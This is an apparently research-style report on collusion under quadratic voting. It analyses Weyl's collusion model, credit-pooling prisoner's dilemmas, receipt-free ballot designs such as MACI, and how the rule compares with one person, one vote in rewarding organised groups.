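A secret group wins a one-sided contest cheaply because the majority expects an easy victory and buys few votes. If the majority suspects collusion, it expects a closer contest and buys more. Weyl regards this reaction as the strongest check on collusion and compares it to new firms entering a market when a cartel raises prices.

In his model, a group that others know might exist can win only part of the time. If it attacked more often, the majority would buy enough votes to make attacking too expensive. The probability that the group attacks and wins is at most about

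*M* × *U* / *W*,

where *W* is now the majority's stake minus that of the opponents outside the group.

Suppose ten million people have a net stake of $10 each in a proposal, or $100 million in all. One hundred opponents with stakes of $1,000 each have a combined stake of $100,000. Multiplied by the size of the group, that is $10 million, so they can win at most about one time in ten. If the same $100,000 is spread among 1,000 people with stakes of $100 each, multiplying by the group's size gives $100 million, and the group can match the majority every time. Adding people therefore strengthens a group even if its total stake stays the same.

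For California, Weyl estimates that if the public expected collusion, 100 of the strongest opponents of same-sex marriage would raise the expected loss from 0.058 percent to about 0.5 percent, and that it would take roughly 1,000 to do significant damage. The 0.5 percent looks far too low. In his own results, the loss without collusion falls with the square root of the electorate, and the number of colluders needed to keep the loss from vanishing grows as the electorate to the power 2/5. Together, these results imply that the loss grows with the number of colluders to the power 5/4, which also follows from the 2017 proof. One hundred colluders would then multiply the loss by about 316. With a further factor of 1.4 that Weyl mentions, the loss would be about 25 percent.

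Weyl may have used the electorate's exponent for the group, because his figure comes out almost exactly if the loss grows with the number of colluders to the power 2/5 instead. The corrected figure is still rough, because the approximations work best when losses are small. If it is accurate, about 27 colluders could cause a 5 percent loss even when the public expected them.

Under Weyl's California assumptions, the size of a dangerous group grows as a power of the number of voters, and the table lists these powers. The last column applies the corrected power to ten million voters and leaves out constant factors, so only the order of magnitude is meaningful.

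| Situation | Weyl's California estimate | Power in the 2015 paper | Corrected power | Ten million voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsuspected group, near tie | 3–7 | 1/10 | 1/10 | 5 |
| Unsuspected group, clear favourite | 3–7 | 1/14 | 1/10 | 5 |
| Members must want to keep the deal, clear favourite | Nearly 100 | 1/5 | 1/10 | 5 |
| Public expects the group, clear favourite | About 1,000 | 2/5 | 2/5 | 631 |

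The exponent 1/14 is a misprint and should be 1/10, because the derivation has a minus sign where the printed version has a plus. The error makes little practical difference, since the fourteenth root of ten million is about 3 and the tenth root is about 5.

To react in this way, real voters would have to estimate how likely a hidden group was, work out how that changed the odds of a tie, and adjust their purchases by fractions of a vote. Kaplow and Kominers (2017) think it most plausible that social and psychological forces would largely determine how people vote, and that their behaviour would show few of the features such analyses depend on. If so, the public might not react at all.

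The same doubt can also count against the colluders. People who vote from habit or duty might keep buying votes even when they expect an easy win, which could protect the result better than if they calculated the odds. In an electorate of ten million, a majority lead of just one vote per hundred people would be 100,000 votes. To cancel it, each member of a group of 1,000 would need to buy 100 votes, at a cost of $10,000.

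Weyl applies a similar analysis to fraud, in which one person votes under several identities. False identities make votes cheaper but, unlike extra colluders, add nothing to the stake, so a fraudster needs more identities than a colluding group needs members. For California, he estimates that a fraudster would need one or two dozen identities if the public didn't suspect fraud, and hundreds of thousands if the public expected it. In the example with a majority stake of $100 million, a person with a $10,000 stake would need about 10,000 identities to match the majority every time.

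### How far do the two accounts conflict?

Goodman and Porter's four colluders and Weyl's thousand are consistent with the same rule. In the small example, the four proponents have a combined stake of $103, and four times that exceeds the opponents' $202. Against a majority with $100 million at stake, four people would need a combined stake of $25 million. Weyl's reassurance is about electorates of millions, so it hardly applies to a committee, a housing co-operative or a village.

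Alert opponents also matter less in the small example. Weyl's secret group benefits from knowing that the contest is closer than others think. Goodman and Porter's colluders have no such advantage, because everyone agrees on the chance of being decisive. If that chance rises equally for everyone, both sides buy proportionally more votes and the four colluders still win. To stop them, the opponents would have to think their own votes were more than twice as likely to be decisive as the colluders think theirs are.

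In a larger electorate, the colluding group must be larger, but it can be a smaller share of the population. If the colluders care as much, on average, as their opponents, who vote separately, the group wins when its size exceeds the square root of the number of opponents. It needs 15 people to beat 200 opponents, or 7.5 percent of their number, and about 3,200 to beat ten million, or 0.03 percent. A union or church with 100,000 members has far more people than it would need in either case.

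Weyl's argument that such a group would be detected works best against secret, illegal conspiracies. It does little against an organisation that openly asks its members to buy votes, unless the law forbids that too. The main obstacle for such an organisation would be its members' temptation to cheat, which should be strong if the majority anticipates the group and the contest becomes close. Weyl does not analyse cheating and outsiders' reactions together. He assumes that outsiders suspect nothing when he calculates whether members would cheat, and that members obey perfectly when he calculates how outsiders would react.

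## Can a pooling agreement hold when ballots are secret?

When voters buy votes with credits, a voter who breaks a pooling agreement gains votes instead of money. Suppose the two friends from the earlier example, who want a bus line and longer library hours, have promised to put 50 of their 100 credits each into each issue. If the bus supporter puts all 100 of hers into the bus line, she casts 10 votes for it and still gets her friend's 7.07. The table shows how many votes the bus line receives from the two friends.

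| | Friend keeps the deal | Friend cheats |
|---|---|---|
| She keeps the deal | 14.14 | 7.07 |
| She cheats | 17.07 | 10 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Each friend does better by cheating, whatever the other does, yet both do better if neither cheats than if both do. A friend who cheats casts 10 votes for her own issue instead of 7.07, a gain of 2.93, while her friend's issue loses 7.07 votes. Weyl found a similar temptation when votes cost money.

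Supporters of quadratic voting often propose secret ballots as a remedy for collusion. If neither party to a pooling agreement can check how the other voted, each has reason to expect the other to cheat, and the agreement should collapse.

### The temptation in larger pools

As before, *n* voters who each care about a different issue can give every issue 10√*n* votes by splitting their credits equally among the issues. A voter who cheats by spending all her credits on her own issue casts 10 votes on it instead of 10/√*n*, so her issue gains 10(1 − 1/√*n*) votes and every other issue loses 10/√*n*.

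| Members | Votes per issue if all keep the deal | Votes a cheat gains | Votes each other issue loses | Honest members needed to beat having no deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.14 | 2.93 | 7.07 | 2 |
| 4 | 20 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| 9 | 30 | 6.67 | 3.33 | 4 |
| 25 | 50 | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| 100 | 100 | 9 | 1 | 11 |

A member's gain from breaking the agreement grows with the size of the pool but stays below 10 votes. As a share of the votes the pool provides, the gain peaks at 25 percent with four members and falls to 9 percent with a hundred.

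A large pool can also survive a lot of cheating. If only 11 of 100 members keep the deal, each of their issues still gets 11 votes, one more than without a deal, although each of the 11 would do even better by cheating. *Quadratic Funding and Matching Funds Requirements* (2020) reports a similar result for quadratic funding, a related scheme in which a central fund tops up donations and favours projects with many donors. Collusion between two donors is a prisoner's dilemma there too, but in larger groups it can stay profitable when some members deviate.

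The more a group gains from pooling, the more reason its members have to cheat. If pooling multiplies a group's votes by *G*, the average member who keeps the deal gives up a fraction 1 − 1/*G* of what her own ballot is worth to her. This follows from the arrow picture, with each vote weighted by how much she cares about the issue. Four single-issue voters double their votes by pooling, but each gives up half the value of her own ballot. The pair who would have split their votes 8 and 6 and 6 and 8 across two issues gain about 1 percent more votes, and each gives up about 1 percent of her ballot's value.

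### What the ballot has to hide

An ordinary secret ballot lets voters hide their choices, but it does not stop pooling partners from revealing theirs. To prevent that, the voting system has to make it impossible for voters to prove how they voted, even if they want to. *B-Privacy* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of protection. Ballot secrecy hides individual votes from observers, receipt-freeness stops voters from proving afterwards how they voted, and coercion resistance does so even when voters have made arrangements with someone beforehand. Pooling partners make such arrangements, so ballot secrecy alone is not enough to stop them.

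Park and Rivest (2017), in *Towards Secure Quadratic Voting*, show that quadratic voting must keep more information secret than ordinary voting, because even an anonymous list of the amounts people spent would help a vote buyer. Suppose one vote costs a cent, and a buyer tells two voters who already favour his candidate to spend exactly $42.13 each. If that unusual figure appears twice on the list, they have almost certainly obeyed. He then reimburses them, spending half of what one person would have paid for the same number of votes.

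Ballots with several issues allow more such signatures. A voter could cast one vote for, one against or none on each of five minor issues, which gives 243 possible patterns and uses at most 5 credits. A pool could assign each member a pattern and look for it in a published list of anonymous ballots. Organisers can prevent this by publishing only the totals.

Vote totals can sometimes reveal how individuals voted. Breckenridge and colleagues studied 3,844 votes in 31 blockchain organisations, whose members vote in proportion to the tokens they hold, and found that exact totals would have revealed a significant fraction of individual choices even if the ballots had been secret. For example, if one member has 1.2 votes and everyone else has exactly 1, she must have voted for the side whose total ends in .2. This method requires knowing how many votes each person cast, so it works less well against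 quadratic voting, where people choose that number privately. But if the rules allow fractions, a member of a pool could make her choice identifiable by casting an unusual fraction of a vote.

### Wax, cash and encrypted receipts

Park and Rivest suggest several ways to run the money version securely. In the simplest, which they present as a toy example, a voter who wants *v* votes pays *v*² in cash for a block of wax of mass *v*. Behind a curtain, she drops it into one of two opaque containers, one for each candidate. Officials melt the wax before opening the containers and weighing it, so nobody can recover the sizes of the blocks. However, the poll worker who sells the wax learns how much each voter buys.

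A more practical design adapts STAR-Vote, an existing system for polling stations:

1. A voting machine takes the voter's choice and her cash. It prints a readable ballot, which she puts in a box, and an encrypted receipt, which she takes home.
2. Officials post all the encrypted votes online next to the voters' names. Each voter can check that her vote is there but cannot decrypt it for anyone else.
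3. The encryption allows anyone to add up the hidden votes and the hidden payments. A minimum number of trustees must work together to decrypt the two totals.

A voter who distrusts the voting machine can challenge it to prove that it encrypted her choice correctly, then start a new ballot. Park and Rivest advise against putting cash machines in polling stations, because the withdrawals would suggest how many votes people had bought.

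Refunds can also reveal what another voter spent. If neighbours in the queue received each other's payments, two friends could stand together and buy any number of votes at no net cost. Each friend's refund would also show her how much the other had spent, and so whether the other had kept the deal. Dividing the money collected equally among all voters avoids both problems in all but the smallest groups.

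Park and Rivest's proposal for low-stakes online surveys combines Helios, an online voting system, with Zerocash, a cryptocurrency design that hides who pays and how much. If people bought the currency only to vote, their purchases would still reveal roughly what they spent. Park and Rivest don't support online voting in government elections because of the risks of vote selling, coercion and malicious software. They also offer no remedy for pooling, which they consider intrinsic to quadratic voting. Partners can still make a pooling agreement and keep it, although Park and Rivest's designs prevent them from proving that they kept it.

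### Voting keys that can be replaced in secret

Votes on a blockchain are harder to keep unprovable, because every message stays on a public record. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, proposed a scheme for this in *Minimal anti-collusion infrastructure*, usually shortened to MACI. It works as follows:

1. Each voter registers a digital key, which she uses to sign her messages, and pays a deposit.
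2. She encrypts her vote so that only an operator can read it, and posts it on the blockchain.
3. She can also post an encrypted message that replaces her key. The operator then ignores anything signed with the old one.
4. After voting closes, the operator publishes the result and a mathematical proof that it is correct, without revealing any individual vote.

Suppose the bus supporter replaces her key and then uses the old one to sign a ballot that splits her credits evenly. She can point to that ballot on the blockchain and prove its contents, but it doesn't count. Her real ballot, signed with the new key, puts all her credits into the bus line. Her friend knows she could have done this, so the ballot she shows him doesn't prove how she voted. She could give him her key instead, but he could then take her deposit.

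In the version in use, however, the operator processes messages in reverse order, so a voter's later votes override her earlier ones, according to *Minimal Anti Collusion Infrastructure (MACI)* by Privacy & Scaling Explorations (2024), the team that develops it. *MACI research problems* (ctrlc03, 2025), a post on the team's forum, adds that this version does not really implement key changes, though a late message can still cancel earlier votes. Yar and Lev (2024), in *Revisiting MPC-MACI*, worry that a briber could try to send the last vote. Pooling partners might similarly meet for the final minutes of voting and send their ballots together.

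The operator is another weak point, because he can read every ballot and could tell each partner whether the other had kept the deal. He can also refuse to finish the count, though he cannot forge or discard votes. Privacy & Scaling Explorations' *Welcome to MACI* acknowledges that the scheme resists collusion only if the operator is honest, and *Towards a Privacy-Preserving Dispute Resolution Protocol on Ethereum* (2023) calls this reliance on a central authority the scheme's one major flaw. Dividing the job among several people would help, but a large enough group of them could still conspire. Interfold, a newer protocol that Buterin has endorsed according to the cryptocurrency news site The Defiant, still depends on a committee.

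Partners could also each create their key inside a sealed device that signs only the agreed ballot, so that neither could cheat. Buterin lists this as a problem his proposal does not solve. Hacking Distributed's *On-Chain Vote Buying and the Rise of Dark DAOs* (2018) argues that this kind of vote buying is possible in any system that lets people create their own keys in an untrusted setting. In a related attack, a voter and a briber jointly create the voter's key. Yar and Lev know of no good defence against this except requiring people to register in person.

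Yar and Lev also object to calling such schemes collusion-resistant. The schemes stop voters from revealing how they voted, but Yar and Lev give collusion in quadratic voting as an example of something this does not prevent.

### What partners can learn from the totals

It is much easier to catch a whole group cheating than one person. In the earlier example, four groups of 25 residents pool credits to give each of their proposals 500 votes. If all the skate park's supporters cheat, their proposal gets 625 votes and the other three get 375 each. With 400 votes against each proposal, the skate park passes and the others fail. If the organisers publish the votes for and against, everyone can see which group cheated. If only one skate park supporter cheats, the skate park gets 505 votes and the others get 495 each, a difference that could easily go unnoticed.

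Partners can also tie rewards to the result of the vote, which nobody has to prove. *MACI and group bribe attacks* describes a briber who promises to pay every voter if his side wins. This costs far more than paying individuals for votes they can prove. Suppose 1,000 voters would each lose $10 if the briber's side won, and each has a one in a thousand chance of deciding the result. If voters can prove how they voted, he can win each one over for slightly more than a cent, or about $10 in all. If he can pay only according to the result, he has to promise each voter more than $10, or over $10,000 in all.

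Groups that pool credits may not need to pay each other, since each can offer the others votes in the next ballot. The ballot's organisers could hide some of the evidence that groups would use to enforce such a bargain. Breckenridge and colleagues propose adding random noise to published totals while always naming the true winner. In their tests on 2,503 proposals in token-weighted votes, this made bribery 3.5 times as expensive on average. The noise would also make it harder to spot a group that broke the bargain, but the public would no longer see the exact margin.

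### Voting together again

People who expect to vote together again have a reason to keep their promises. Suppose the two friends will stop pooling for good if either catches the other cheating. A cheat gains 2.93 votes now and loses 4.14 in each later ballot. If she is certain to be caught, she does better by keeping the agreement as long as the chance of another joint ballot is at least 41 percent after every ballot. For a pool of *n* single-issue voters that would break up after any betrayal, the minimum chance is 1/(√*n* + 1), or one in three for four members and one in eleven for a hundred.

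Secrecy raises these minimums by making cheating harder to detect. If the friends would notice only one betrayal in four, the required chance rises from 41 to 74 percent. In a large pool, a single cheat costs each issue so few votes that members might never notice.

Yu and colleagues warn that collusion could persist in Optimism's funding rounds for software projects if the same people vote every time, because the benefits of continuing to work together could outweigh those of a single betrayal. They recommend changing the voters often, although they recognise that few people may have the expertise to judge the projects. New voters may also already know one another, and a town cannot replace its residents between referendums. Yu and colleagues also suggest that colluding is probably unwise unless future collusion is certain, which seems too strong because a 41 percent chance is enough when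 partners can detect cheating.

### Loyalty and voting instructions

Many people keep promises even when nobody can check. David Sally's 1995 review of more than a hundred experiments, *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, found that people cooperated a little under half the time on average. In one-off games, letting them talk face to face first raised the rate by roughly 45 percentage points. Pooling partners have to talk to make a deal, so the higher rate is probably the better guide to how often they would keep it if they met in person. It may be too high for deals between anonymous accounts.

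Cheating also gains a member little in a large electorate, as in the money version. If the bus line is worth $1,000 to its supporter and each extra vote has a one in 10,000 chance of changing the result, her 2.93 extra votes are worth about 29 cents.

Solidarity can make an agreement almost unnecessary. If each friend comes to care about the other's issue 41 percent as much as her own, each will cast about 9.24 votes on her own issue and 3.83 on the other without promising anything. Each issue then gets 13.07 votes, close to the 14.14 it would get by pooling. A secret ballot cannot prevent this, because both friends are voting for what they want. Many political alliances also form this way, as groups persuade one another that their causes belong together.

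A party or union could coordinate its members' votes without private negotiation by publishing a recommended ballot for them to copy. Australian parties already hand out cards suggesting how to rank every candidate, and many voters follow them even though their ballots are secret.

Such advice can work even if many members ignore it. Suppose a union has 1,000 drivers who care only about the bus line and 1,000 librarians who care only about library hours, and it recommends an even split. If half of each group complies and the rest put everything into their own issue, each issue gets about 12,070 votes instead of the 10,000 it would get if nobody complied, which is half the gain from full compliance.

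Uneven compliance is more of a problem. If 80 percent of the librarians follow the advice but only 20 percent of the drivers do, library hours get about 9,070 votes and the bus line about 15,070. The librarians would have done better without the agreement, and they can see this in the totals. A union that wants the agreement to last needs similar compliance from both groups.

### Partners who can predict each other

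Partners may not need proof of how the other voted if they can predict each other beforehand. For example, some computer programs play a prisoner's dilemma after reading each other's code. A program called FairBot cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots always cooperate without seeing each other's moves, because a result in logic called Löb's theorem guarantees that each will find the proof.

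People are harder to read, but rough predictions might be enough. Suppose the library supporter keeps the deal only if she predicts that the bus supporter will, and her predictions are right with probability *a*. The bus line can then expect these totals:

- If the bus supporter keeps the deal, 14.14*a* + 7.07(1 − *a*) votes.
- If she cheats, 10*a* + 17.07(1 − *a*) votes.

Keeping the deal gives the higher total if *a* is above about 71 percent.

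Her friend has already made the prediction by the time she votes. On the usual view, her choice in the booth cannot affect what her friend has decided, so she should cheat and gain 2.93 votes either way. Under functional decision theory, she should instead choose as if her decision also settled any accurate prediction of it. If her friend predicts well and she would cheat in the booth, she should expect her friend to have foreseen it and cheated too.

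Among ordinary voters, whether a pooling agreement holds depends largely on whether they can appear honest and then change their minds. Old friends may find this difficult, but people who know each other that well often keep their promises out of loyalty anyway. The argument matters more for partners who can inspect each other's decision-making directly, as the programs do.

By the same reasoning, voters might all be able to commit themselves not to pool, but that would require trust across the whole electorate, whereas two people can pool if they trust each other.

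### Strangers and established groups

Ballot secrecy works best against one-off deals between strangers, including sales of credits for cash. Strangers have no shared history and no future votes to coordinate, so they depend on proof of how the other party voted. Secrecy does much less against families, congregations and unions, whose members can rely on loyalty, repeated dealings and public voting advice. It may therefore widen the gap between organised and disorganised voters, because it breaks up improvised pools but leaves established ones largely intact.

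In *A Flexible Design for Funding Public Goods*, Buterin, Hitzig and Weyl (2018) describe a similar difficulty in quadratic funding. A cartel member has little reason to contribute if she can leave the cost to others, but measures that discourage collusion can conflict with efforts to build a community. Buterin et al. expect a friendly small town to need different safeguards from a blockchain community whose members are diverse and trust one another little. The town can easily provide private polling booths, but its residents may keep their deals anyway. The blockchain community would gain more from making votes impossible to prove, but this is much harder to guarantee because its members vote remotely with keys they control.

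## Does quadratic voting reward organisation more than one person, one vote does?

Organised groups also have an advantage under one person, one vote, which is one reason parties, unions and lobbies exist. Which rule rewards organisation more depends largely on whether people buy votes with credits or money. Single-issue groups gain less by joining forces under quadratic voting than under one person, one vote if they use credits, but a group that acts together gains far more under quadratic voting if it uses money.

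### Hanson's argument about blocs

In *Trade quarks, not votes*, Hanson (2015, January) asked what would happen if people could save votes for later elections or trade them. Two weeks later, on Overcoming Bias, he said his main worry about the credit version of quadratic voting was collusion.

Hanson argues that because a bloc's chance of being decisive is roughly proportional to the number of votes it controls, a bloc of 1,000 people has much more reason than a single voter to make sure its members vote and know which side serves them. Under ordinary voting, this advantage levels off once all the members vote for that side. Quadratic voting also lets the bloc buy extra votes, and its incentive to do so keeps growing with its size.

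Suppose 1,000 people share an interest under one person, one vote. If 60 percent of them usually vote, and one in ten of those picks the wrong side by mistake, they cast 540 votes for their interest and 60 against it, a net 480. Perfect organisation would roughly double this to 1,000. The proportional gain would be the same for a million people with the same habits. In the money version of quadratic voting, if nobody cheats and outsiders do not react, 1,000 people who act in their joint interest buy 1,000 times as many votes as they would separately, and a million people buy a million times as many.

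The argument works less well for the credits that Hanson had in mind, because like-minded people gain nothing by pooling them. In every election, a bloc of 1,000 has 1,000 times as much at stake as one member, so it has no reason to move credits from one election to another. The bloc can still remind forgetful members to vote, as it can under one person, one vote.

In a later correction to the post, Hanson wrote that he had been wrong to say that a bloc's gains stop once its members are sure to vote and sure how to vote. Members can also gain by trading votes among themselves, and this gain continues as groups get larger, under both ordinary and quadratic voting. He did not work out which rule gives the larger gain.

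### A formula for the gain from pooling

A commenter on Overcoming Bias thought Hanson had the comparison backwards. The commenter considered voting rules in which the price of votes rises as some power of their number, and argued that a higher power gives people more reason to collude. The power is 2 in quadratic voting, and one person, one vote is the limit as the power goes to infinity. The commenter also described political parties and representative democracy as attempts to open collusive voting to scrutiny.

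The comment appeals to intuition and gives no calculation. The derivation below is original, and it supports the commenter for groups that each care about one issue:

1. Suppose *v* votes cost *v* to the power *a*, and everyone has *B* credits. A person who spends them all on one issue casts *B*^(1/*a*) votes.
2. Take *k* groups of *n* people, each group caring about a different issue. Separately, they give each issue *n* × *B*^(1/*a*) votes.
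3. If everyone in all *k* groups instead puts *B*/*k* credits into each issue, each issue gets *kn* × (*B*/*k*)^(1/*a*) votes.
4. Dividing the second total by the first gives a pooling gain of *k*^(1 − 1/*a*).

| Groups | Flat price (*a* = 1) | *a* = 1.5 | Quadratic voting (*a* = 2) | *a* = 3 | One person, one vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 1.26 | 1.41 | 1.59 | 2 |
| 4 | 1 | 1.59 | 2 | 2.52 | 4 |
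| 9 | 1 | 2.08 | 3 | 4.33 | 9 |
| 25 | 1 | 2.92 | 5 | 8.55 | 25 |

If every vote takes the same number of credits, spreading votes among more people saves no credits. Under one person, one vote, a voter who cares only about the bus line cannot move her library vote to it, so she loses nothing by giving that vote to a library supporter, who values it. Quadratic voting lies between these two systems, because she can move her credits to the bus line, but each additional credit adds fewer votes than the last.

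In the earlier example, each of four proposals had 25 supporters and 40 opponents, and the supporters turned four defeats into four victories by pooling credits. Under one person, one vote, each proposal loses by 25 to 40 if the groups vote separately. If all 100 supporters vote for all four, each wins by 100 to 40. (If the opponents trade votes as well, each proposal loses by 100 to 160, the original ratio.)

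Much smaller groups can therefore win by trading votes under one person, one vote than under quadratic voting. If *k* groups of equal size trade votes, each must be larger than 1/*k* of its opposition, compared with 1/√*k* under quadratic voting. If each proposal has 40 opponents, four groups need 11 members each under one person, one vote and 21 each under quadratic voting.

These deals should also be easier to keep under one person, one vote. A member who breaks a four-way pool under quadratic voting gains 5 votes on her own issue. Under one person, one vote, she has already cast her only vote on that issue, so breaking the deal saves her only the effort of filling in the rest of the ballot.

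A voter has a reason to cheat her allies if their proposals would harm her. Casella and Macé describe laboratory experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy in which people voted on one proposal after another, with every vote on record. Participants could support someone else's proposal against their own interest, hoping the other person would return the favour. They cooperated only part of the time, and early proposals passed more often than later ones.

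Posner and Weyl argue that majority rule lets majorities take from minorities and makes every group spend resources to avoid being left out of the majority. Farmers, commuters and parents of young children are among their examples of groups that can suffer if they fail to form a majority coalition.

### When voters have opinions on everything

The formula assumes that people otherwise abstain on issues they do not care about. But many voters have at least a mild opinion on most questions, and under one person, one vote a mild opinion counts as much as a strong one.

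Suppose each of the 100 supporters cares one-tenth as much about each of the other three proposals as about her own. Under quadratic voting with 100 credits, she casts about 9.85 votes on her own proposal and 0.99 on each of the others. The table gives the votes for and against each proposal, assuming the opponents vote only on the proposal they oppose.

| Supporters' view of the other three proposals | Ordinary rule, no deal | Ordinary rule, deal | Quadratic voting, no deal | Quadratic voting, deal |
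|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 25–40 | 100–40 | 250–400 | 500–400 |
| Mildly in favour | 100–40 | 100–40 | 320–400 | 500–400 |
| Mildly against | 25–115 | 100–40 | 246–474 | 500–400 |

If the supporters mildly favour one another's proposals, all four pass under one person, one vote without any deal. Under quadratic voting they pass only if the supporters pool credits, so quadratic voting rewards organisation more in this case. If the supporters mildly dislike one another's proposals, one person, one vote rewards a deal more than in any other row, because 75 opponents of each proposal switch to voting for it. One person, one vote therefore gives natural allies little reason to negotiate and mild opponents a strong one, while quadratic voting gives both a reason.

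The formula also assumes that issues are separable, meaning that how much a voter values one result does not depend on the others. This may not hold if, for example, a new bus line is worth more when the stadium on its route is also built. The formula further assumes that each issue gets its own vote, but legislatures and elections usually combine issues, since a bill can contain many measures and a candidate stands for many policies.

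Under the ordinary rule, whoever writes the bills can exploit this. Casella and Macé describe an example by Odilon Câmara and Jon Eguia with three voters and three proposals. Each voter gains 3 from one proposal and loses 2 from each of the others. In separate votes, each proposal fails by two to one. A single bill containing all three would leave each voter 1 worse off, so it would fail too. But whoever writes the bills can split the proposals into three bills, each containing half of two proposals. Two voters gain 0.5 from each bill and the third loses 2, so every bill passes by two to one. All three voters end up 1 worse off than if nothing had passed.

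Quadratic voting would stop this if the voters acted separately. Each bill has one opponent with a stake of 2 and two supporters with a combined stake of 1, so it would fail by two to one. One person, one vote gives power to whoever can assemble narrow majorities of voters with weak preferences, and quadratic voting reduces that power.

### The comparison reverses when votes cost money

The pooling formula holds each person's budget fixed. When votes cost money, members of a colluding group also spend more, and this increase depends on the price in the opposite way to the effect of pooling.

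Suppose *M* people have equal stakes in the same result, and *v* votes cost *v* to the power *a* in money. If the group acts for its joint benefit, each member counts a benefit *M* times as large as her own. The price of one more vote rises in proportion to *v* to the power *a* − 1, so each member buys *M*^(1/(*a* − 1)) times as many votes as before. For a group of 100, this gives:

| Price | Factor by which joint action multiplies votes |
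|---|---|
| *a* = 1.5 | 10,000 |
| Quadratic voting (*a* = 2) | 100 |
| *a* = 3 | 10 |
| One person, one vote | 1 |

This calculation is also original to this report. It treats the chance of being decisive as fixed and assumes that members keep their promises, so the large factors are upper limits. The table leaves out the gain a group can still make under one person, one vote by raising turnout. As Hanson argued, that gain is limited.

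A steeper price therefore makes organisation more rewarding when budgets are fixed and priorities differ, and less rewarding when people can spend more money on a shared cause. The commenter's reply holds for credits and single-issue groups, but it does not answer Hanson's objection to the version that uses money.

Organisations can also influence what their members believe. In *Will quadratic voting produce optimal public policy?*, Goodman and Porter point out that interest groups supply information cheaply to their members, and that money can spread information as well as buy votes. When votes are bought with money, a union that convinces its members that their votes are twice as likely to be decisive will double the number they buy. Under one person, one vote, the same message can only persuade more of them to turn out.

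Goodman and Porter conclude that quadratic voting favours organised groups and concentrated interests, and will make matters worse to the extent that the present system already gives them too much weight. But if a small group with a great deal at stake currently loses to an indifferent majority, as in the park example, the same bias could improve the result.

### How vote trading works under majority rule

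Vote trading under majority rule has a long history. Casella and Macé quote the political scientist Arthur Bentley, who in 1908 called it "the most characteristic legislative process". They say rigorous data on vote trading are hard to collect, so most of what researchers know comes from theory and laboratory experiments.

Early theorists hoped that vote trading would make majority rule more responsive to strong preferences. William Riker and Steven Brams showed in 1973 that it can instead leave everybody worse off. In their example, which Casella and Macé set out in full, three voters decide on six proposals. All six would pass without trading, and each voter would gain 2 overall. Then pairs of voters start to swap votes, and each swap defeats two proposals:

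| Stage | Proposals that pass | Voter 1's total | Voter 2's total | Voter 3's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No trades | 6 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Voters 2 and 3 trade | 4 | −4 | 4 | 4 |
| Voters 1 and 2 trade | 2 | −2 | 6 | −2 |
| Voters 1 and 3 trade | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each trade gives the two people who make it a gain of 2 each, but the third person loses 6, so after three trades everyone has a net loss of 2.

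The harm in the example comes from deals that leave someone out. If all three could negotiate together, they would return to the original result. More generally, if groups of any size can trade, and trading reaches a point where no group wants to trade further, then no other result would be better for everyone.

A trade under majority rule also requires each side to offer a vote that can change a result. Casella and Macé note that a person on the losing side of every issue has nothing of value to offer, so permanent minorities cannot trade their way out of defeat. The formula for one person, one vote is therefore limited, because it counts how many votes a coalition can gather, but small groups will find partners only if the extra votes are enough to win.

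### Trading with and without leaders

*Vote Trading With and Without Party Leaders* (Casella, Palfrey and Turban, 2014) reports an experiment on whether vote trading works better when leaders coordinate it. The participants were 197 students at New York University and the California Institute of Technology. In each of 25 rounds, two sides disagreed about one decision. A computer gave each participant a random value between 1 and 100 for winning, and participants could buy and sell votes for points before the decision was made by majority vote.

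In some sessions, five people traded individually, three on one side and two on the other. In others, a single leader represented each side, with three votes against two. In a third set, two leaders had one vote each. The table shows what theory predicted for the unequal sides.

| | Leaders trade | Individuals trade |
|---|---|---|
| Minority wins, predicted | 25% | 52.5% |
| Minority wins that would give the highest total value | 50% | 22.5% |
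| Total value with trading, as a share of the maximum | 94% | 84.2% |
| Total value without trading, as a share of the maximum | 75% | 95% |

The ideal share of minority wins differs because each leader had one random value regardless of the size of their side, while the individuals' values added up.

When leaders trade for their groups, the minority should win too rarely. The majority's leader controls the decision, and the minority's leader offers only half of what winning is worth to her, so she can buy it only if it is worth at least twice as much to her as to the majority's leader. When individuals trade, the person who cares most on each side tries to buy a majority of the votes, and everybody else sells. The outcome then depends on those two people, so the larger side loses the advantage of having more voters.

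The results from the last 15 rounds matched these predictions. The minority won too rarely to maximise total value in every session with leaders of unequal sides, and too often in every session with individual trading. Total value was always higher than simple majority voting would have produced when leaders traded, and always lower when individuals did. Leaders of unequal sides completed 57 percent of the trades that would have raised the total value.

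The experiment suggests that organisation can make vote trading less harmful, but either both sides had leaders or neither did, so it did not test the main worry about pooling, that an organised group could outvote a disorganised one. Participants also traded votes for money on a single issue, whereas pooling partners exchange support across several. Casella and colleagues suggest studying such exchanges next.

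### Trades between strangers

Jones (2025), in *Equilibria and group welfare in vote trading systems*, models vote trading across two issues. Eleven committee members have opinions on both issues, with strengths from 0 to 1, and nobody abstains. Two members who do not know each other's views can swap votes, so that one gets two votes on the first issue and the other gets two on the second.

A trade has to overturn a majority to change anything, so it usually hurts more people than it helps. If all strengths of opinion are equally likely, a trade can be expected to benefit the committee as a whole only if the trader's strengths of opinion on the two issues differ by more than two-thirds of the maximum. Only one trade in nine meets this condition, and the average trade reduces the committee's total welfare by about 0.08.

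Jones then used survey answers from American voters on ten issues, including background checks for gun buyers, health spending and a universal basic income. About a third of the trades helped the group, and the average effect was again a loss of about 0.08.

The result depends heavily on voters' preferences. In an example Jones constructed, about half the voters on each issue opposed it strongly and the other half barely favoured it. About 95 percent of trades helped the group, because they let strong opponents defeat lukewarm supporters. Quadratic voting improves on majority rule in the same kind of case.

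Jones's traders are strangers who meet at random, so we can infer little from the model about a union that knows its members and negotiates with a known partner. Casella and Macé describe pooling with credits as very similar to vote trading, but in 2020 they knew of no precise analysis of how it would work under quadratic voting. Georgescu and colleagues have since studied when groups can save credits by colluding, but their work does not settle whether the resulting decisions are better or worse than those of organised groups under majority rule.

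### Coalition or collusion?

Some defenders of quadratic voting see pooling as ordinary political organising rather than collusion, with groups that have different causes supporting one another until they have enough votes to win. They cite the Teamsters, an American union known for representing truck drivers, which allied with the civil rights movement in the 1960s. The alliance was open and lawful, and most people would call it solidarity. On this view, free societies depend largely on people helping one another with their separate aims, so a voting rule is better if it encourages such help.

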